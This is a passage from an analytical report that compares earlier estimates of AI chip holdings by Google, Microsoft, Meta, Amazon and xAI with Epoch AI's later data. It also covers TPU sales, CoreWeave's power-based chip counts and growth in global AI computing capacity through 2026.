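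The first is that the recount omits older TPUs. It begins in the last quarter of 2022, but Google had been using TPUs for years, and the TPUv4 was available to cloud customers by May 2022. The second is the switch to 8-bit precision, which leaves the H100e values of the v5e and v5p unchanged but halves the TPUv4's from 0.28 to 0.14. Restoring the old definition adds only about 40,000 H100e to the recount through June, because few of the chips in the table are v4s, but it would matter more for the missing TPUs.

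A rough correction is possible using the 2024 inputs, which included about 1.5 million TPUs for what was presumably 2022. If these were all v4s, they would add about 420,000 H100e at 16-bit precision. But the same inputs included 2 million TPUs for 2023, based on TechInsights, while the recount has only about 1 million for that year. Halving the earlier volume as well would reduce the addition to 210,000 H100e. On the original definition, Google would then have had between 720,000 and 930,000 H100e of TPUs by June 2024. This supports the October 2024 wording of "at least 600,000", which was probably conservative.

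The disagreement over 2023 matters more than the matching totals. TechInsights and Epoch AI both used Broadcom's revenue, but one count is twice the other, so their assumptions about prices and the customer split must differ a lot. The recount also depends on a mix of TPU versions that Epoch AI worked out largely from conversations with experts. Of these sources, only SemiAnalysis's power figure doesn't depend on Broadcom's revenue. For 2024, heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* (2024), an article on Omdia's estimates, gives about 1.5 million TPUs, while Epoch AI's table gives 2.2 million.

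### AMD chips at Meta and Microsoft

The original estimate left out AMD because its revenue was small, but revenue understates AMD's share of computing power. The MI300X cost around $12,500 and counts as 1.32 H100e, so it provided about three times as much peak speed per dollar as an H100.

Epoch AI's table lists AMD sales of about 173,000 H100e in the first half of 2024, including 152,000 from MI300Xs. Omdia counted 173,000 AMD chips for Meta and 96,000 for Microsoft over the whole year, according to heise online. Those counts are roughly 50 and 30 percent of the MI300Xs in Epoch AI's table. Applying those percentages to the first half gives Meta about 76,000 H100e and Microsoft 46,000. Omitting these chips would then have made the original estimate too low by almost a quarter of its value for Meta and less than a tenth for Microsoft.

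These shares may be too high, since two customers rarely buy 80 percent of a product and Epoch AI has no second source for them. But even if they are right, Google still ranks first. With AMD's chips included, the later data show about 645,000 H100e for Microsoft at the end of July 2024 and about 750,000 for Google, not counting Google's older TPUs.

### Amazon's own chips

Amazon's own chips at first look like a much bigger omission. Epoch AI's January 2026 table gives Amazon about 132,000 H100e of them in every quarter of 2024. Adding two quarters' worth would more than double the original estimate of 240,000 H100e, which covered Nvidia chips.

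These rows are the least reliable in the table. Each quarter includes 250,000 older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips, which Epoch AI labels "more speculative", and 125,000 Trainium2s. But CRN's *Amazon Q3 2024 Earnings* (2024) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors Trainium2 would start to ramp up over "the next few weeks". Constellation Research's *AWS posts Q3 revenue up 19% from a year ago* quotes him adding that Amazon had repeatedly asked its manufacturers for more chips than planned. Some chips may have left the factory before the ramp-up, but an even 125,000 per quarter from January is very unlikely.

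Epoch AI also got the total wrong. It had estimated 2.5 million Trainium2s through 2025, mainly from the size of Amazon's data centers, and was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times the company's own count. Epoch AI has since adopted Amazon's figure and now attributes about 300,000 of those chips to 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell disclosure, by comparison, differed from Epoch AI's model by 15 percent. A larger error for Amazon is to be expected, since Nvidia reports its chip revenue and Amazon doesn't.

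Epoch AI's revised 2024 range for Amazon's older chips is 200,000 to 1 million. The low end is based on a SemiAnalysis chart, and the high end on Omdia's count of 1.3 million Amazon chips of all types. Omdia's numbers for in-house chips may be too high. It also put Meta's in-house chips at about 1.5 million in 2024, but in March 2026 Meta disclosed only "hundreds of thousands".

If Amazon received half of the older chips by June 2024, those chips were equivalent to between 19,000 and 96,000 H100e, or 8 to 40 percent of its estimated Nvidia holdings. Any delivered before 2024 would add to that. The original estimate correctly excluded Trainium2, which had barely begun to arrive, but it was probably too low for Amazon because it left out the older chips.

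## Projections for the end of 2025 and growth since

The October 2024 estimate stopped at the middle of that year. The LessWrong post of November 2024, which drew on much of the same evidence, projected how many AI chips Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI (founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX) would own at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has since made its own estimates for that date, so the projections can be compared with them.

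### How the post made its projections

The main input was the number of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each company would buy in 2025. The post counted each one as 2.2 H100s, the best estimate for training at the time. The calculation was roughly:

*holding at end of 2025 = holding at end of 2024 + (2.2 × Blackwells bought ÷ Nvidia's fraction of new computing power)*

The fraction accounts for chips that a company designs itself. The post set it at one third for Google, three quarters for Amazon, and effectively 1 for the others.

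Most of the purchase figures came from the 2024 State of AI report, an annual industry survey. Its figures were 700,000 to 1.4 million Blackwells for Microsoft, 400,000 for Google and 360,000 for Amazon. The post's figure for Meta was an assumption, about 80 percent of Microsoft's purchases. Musk had said that xAI would have a cluster of 300,000 running by summer 2025, and the post's range for xAI was 200,000 to 400,000 by the end of the year.

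The post's projection for Google starts from 1 to 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024. Google's 400,000 Blackwells would add 400,000 × 2.2, or 0.88 million. If Nvidia supplied only a third of Google's new computing power, the total increase would be three times as large, or 2.64 million. This gives 3.6 to 4.1 million, which the post widened slightly to 3.5 to 4.2 million. The post says it cut the purchase figures by 15 percent to account for chips delivered in 2024, but its range for Google can be reproduced only with the full 400,000.

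### How the projections turned out

Epoch AI estimated that Google owned around 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and the xAI figure comes from the notes to the ownership dataset. The middle column below shows each projection recalculated with Epoch AI's current value for a Blackwell, about 2.5 H100e.

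| Million H100e, end of 2025 | Projected | Projected, at 2.5 per Blackwell | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.5 to 4.2 | 3.9 to 4.6 | about 5 |
| Microsoft | 2.5 to 3.1 | 2.8 to 3.4 | just under 3.5 |
| Meta | 1.9 to 2.5 | 2.1 to 2.8 | 2.25 |
| Amazon | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.8 | about 2.5 |
| xAI | 0.55 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.1 | about 0.55 |

Meta's total was within its projected range, and xAI's was at the bottom of its range. The other three companies had more than projected, and Amazon exceeded its projection by a much larger percentage than the other two. The midpoints of the five projected ranges add up to about 11 million H100e, and the later estimates add up to nearly 14 million.

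The author described the ranges as spans in which a plausible best guess might fall, rather than as confidence intervals, so three results outside them are weaker evidence against the projections than three results outside a 90% interval would be. The outcomes are also estimates. Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, and at the low end Google's total would be about 4.2 million, the top of the projected range. Epoch AI also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, so its totals for those two companies are probably a little low.

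### In-house chips explain the biggest misses

The post was nearly right about how many Nvidia chips Google and Amazon would buy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, or a little over 9 million H100e. It also estimates that Google and Amazon each accounted for about 9 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, which implies that each bought roughly 0.85 million H100e. The post had projected 0.88 million for Google and 0.79 million for Amazon.

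Google's TPUs added about 3 million H100e in 2025, while the post's assumptions allowed for less than 1.8 million. The author had assumed that Google spent twice as much on TPUs as on Nvidia chips and got the same computing power per dollar from both. Epoch AI's figures suggest that this overestimated Google's spending on TPUs and underestimated the computing power it got per dollar. Google spent about $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025, less than the roughly $18 billion that a 9 percent share of Nvidia's data center revenue implies. In Epoch AI's sales table, the TPU v6e, the main version that year, costs about $4,400 per H100e, compared with about $14,600 for Nvidia's B200.

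For Amazon, the post allowed about 0.26 million H100e of new in-house chips in 2025. The 1.4 million Trainium2s that Amazon later disclosed come to about 0.94 million H100e, and most of them arrived in 2025. The starting point was also too low. The bottom of Amazon's range implies that it owned only about 250,000 H100e at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's later data give it more than that in Nvidia chips alone. By the end of 2025 about half of Amazon's computing power came from its own chips. (Network World credits the other half to AMD, but this must mean Nvidia.)

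The post's projection for Microsoft was off by less, for several reasons. Epoch AI's data show that Microsoft had about 950,000 H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2024, and perhaps 130,000 more from AMD, while the post assumed a starting total of 750,000 to 900,000. Counting each Blackwell as 2.2 H100e instead of 2.5 accounts for about another 300,000 of the difference.

Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 was also higher than expected, at close to $200 billion compared with the post's forecast of $173 billion. The post based its company ranges on reported orders and not on Nvidia's total, so the higher sales explain less than they seem to. The post forecast production of about 5 million Blackwells, which was much too high. Epoch AI's model estimates 2.3 million from January to late October 2025, which suggests a little over 3 million for the year. At $37,000 each, 5 million Blackwells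 would have cost $185 billion, more than the post's entire forecast for Nvidia's data center revenue.

The post's projection for Microsoft was still close because it overestimated the total number of Blackwells but underestimated Microsoft's share. It projected that Microsoft would buy about 850,000 of 5 million Blackwells, which it calculated would be 12 percent of Nvidia's total revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounts for 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue.

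### Counting from buildings and power

Epoch AI estimates xAI's total by adding up the computing power running at the company's two large data centers near Memphis, using estimates for particular dates and xAI's statements about which chips are in each building. In Epoch AI's site data, Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 280,000 by November 2025, and Colossus 2 had another 280,000 by October 2025. The total excludes a smaller site in Atlanta with about 12,000 chips and includes all of Colossus 2, although outside investors own part of it.

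A count like this leaves out most chips that a company has bought but not switched on. Colossus 2 doubled to 560,000 H100e between mid-January and early April 2026, and xAI may well have owned some of those extra chips by the end of 2025. If so, its true holding then was further inside the projected range than the table shows. The other four companies' figures are based on sales, so they include chips still on their way to a data center.

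SemiAnalysis points out the same lag between when a building is ready and when its chips are running. The dates themselves are also uncertain. Epoch AI says in its ownership notes that Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100e installed by September 2025, but Epoch AI's site data show 130,000 in late September and 250,000 only in late December.

CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, is a better case for this kind of count because it publishes its power capacity. Its capacity rose from 70 megawatts at the end of 2023 to 360 at the end of 2024, while it added 197,000 chips. The increase of 290 megawatts works out to 1,472 watts per added chip. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so the rest goes to the server and other computing equipment.

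In 2025 CoreWeave stopped giving chip counts but continued to report its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts by December. Estimating the number of chips from power requires a guess about which types CoreWeave had. The 260 megawatts it added in the last quarter would support about 177,000 H100s, or about 120,000 Blackwells with the computing power of 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought chips in the same proportions as Nvidia's customers outside China and began operating them after a delay. It set the delay at one quarter for the first half of 2025, shortening to about five weeks by the end of the year, reasoning that CoreWeave couldn't afford to leave billions of dollars of chips idle.

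Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000, or 852,000 including chips waiting for power. As a check, Epoch AI applied typical rental prices to its chip count and got $4.93 billion of revenue for the year, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. The interval is much narrower than those for the hyperscalers (the largest data-center operators), but it only covers the inputs Epoch AI chose to vary, and the assumption about the chip mix could be wrong by more than the interval suggests.

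Chip counts at individual data centers also give some independent support for the Amazon figure. Two Amazon data centers used by Anthropic, in New Carlisle and Madison, together had about 680,000 H100e at the end of 2025, half of the lowest total the post projected for the whole company.

For most owners, though, the buildings are too scattered for this method to replace revenue-based estimates. The Google sites in the same data add up to about 940,000 H100e at the end of 2025, less than a fifth of Google's estimated total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its site tracker's coverage at 44 percent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, across 86 sites.

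### How fast the total is growing

Epoch AI reported on 9 January 2026 that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3 times a year (90% interval: 2.7 to 4.1). On 29 October it published a slower rate of 2.5 times a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. According to Epoch AI, capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as Nvidia's H100 went into mass production after the release of ChatGPT.

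The October number is lower because its trend leaves out the surge of 2023, which the January trend included by starting in 2022. It doesn't mean that growth slowed during 2026. The January sales table also shows the slower rate when measured from the first quarter of 2024. Its quarterly total rises from about 0.92 million H100e in that quarter to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 2.6 times a year. Epoch AI saw signs of a further slowdown in the October data, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July.

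Both trends describe the flow of new chips, although the January headline reads as if it were about the stock. The two grow at the same rate only if the flow has been growing steadily for a long time. In any year,

*growth of the stock = 1 + (chips added this year ÷ stock at the end of last year)*

At the end of 2024 the world's stock was about 6.7 million H100e, of which about 5 million had been added that year. Epoch AI found that additions grew 2.7-fold in 2025, to about 13.5 million, tripling the stock to about 20 million. The stock grew faster than the additions because almost no chips had accumulated before the surge of 2023 and 2024. If additions grew 2.5-fold each year from 2026, the stock would grow about 2.7-fold in 2026, and its annual growth would then keep falling toward 2.5-fold. These figures ignore retired chips, which so far are few compared with new ones.

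The growth rate also depends on the unit. Epoch AI found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure is based on the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI introduced on its *AI chips* page on 9 November. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 shows that the average H100e of hardware could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Ownership figures in H100e therefore increasingly understate the inference capacity of companies with the newest systems.

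### TPUs that may not belong to Google

Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That was twice the second quarter's total and half of all the TPU capacity Google had at the end of 2025. Nearly all the growth from a year earlier came from faster chips. Epoch AI's January table has about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, averaging about 1 H100e each, compared with 800,000 averaging 2.5 H100e a year later.

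Epoch AI could reasonably assign every TPU to Google until the end of 2025, but it no longer can, because Google has started selling TPU systems to other companies. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic alone wanted at least 1 million TPUs. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* lists Anthropic's orders of Ironwood, the seventh TPU generation, among the shipments that were increasing in 2026.

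It isn't clear who will own these chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged financing for Anthropic's data centers, starting with $35 billion in June for a one-gigawatt deployment already under way. At the Abilene site's ratio of 864 H100e per megawatt, a gigawatt would power nearly 0.9 million H100e, though the ratio for TPUs will differ. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic will also get access to about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPU capacity from 2027. If Anthropic rents that capacity, it would still count as Google's.

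Google's lead at the end of 2025 was too large for this to affect the ranking then, but it makes any extrapolation to 2026 unreliable. Epoch AI's company totals also stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its calculation of the hyperscalers' share of the world total because the ownership data were not final.

The combined share of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. This trend may not last. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia attributed slightly over half of its data center revenue to its five largest cloud and hyperscale customers, and said that other customers were leading its growth. Earlier in 2025, it had attributed about half to the large cloud providers, not including Meta.

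### How much AI developers use

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier. The estimate starts from OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, so it is debatable which chips count as theirs. For example, OpenAI's total could include or exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that such choices change the results by around 10 to 25 percent.

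OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, less than a fifth of the world's stock. Google and Meta owned about another third of the stock, but their AI laboratories shared those chips with cloud customers and the companies' other products. Even if the laboratories used half of those chips, the five developers together would have used less than 40 percent of the world's stock.

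OpenAI and Anthropic's share of computing power is growing, however. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's total tripled. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending was growing about fourfold a year. It has also begun using a competitor's chips. State of AI reports that xAI has leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic since May 2026.
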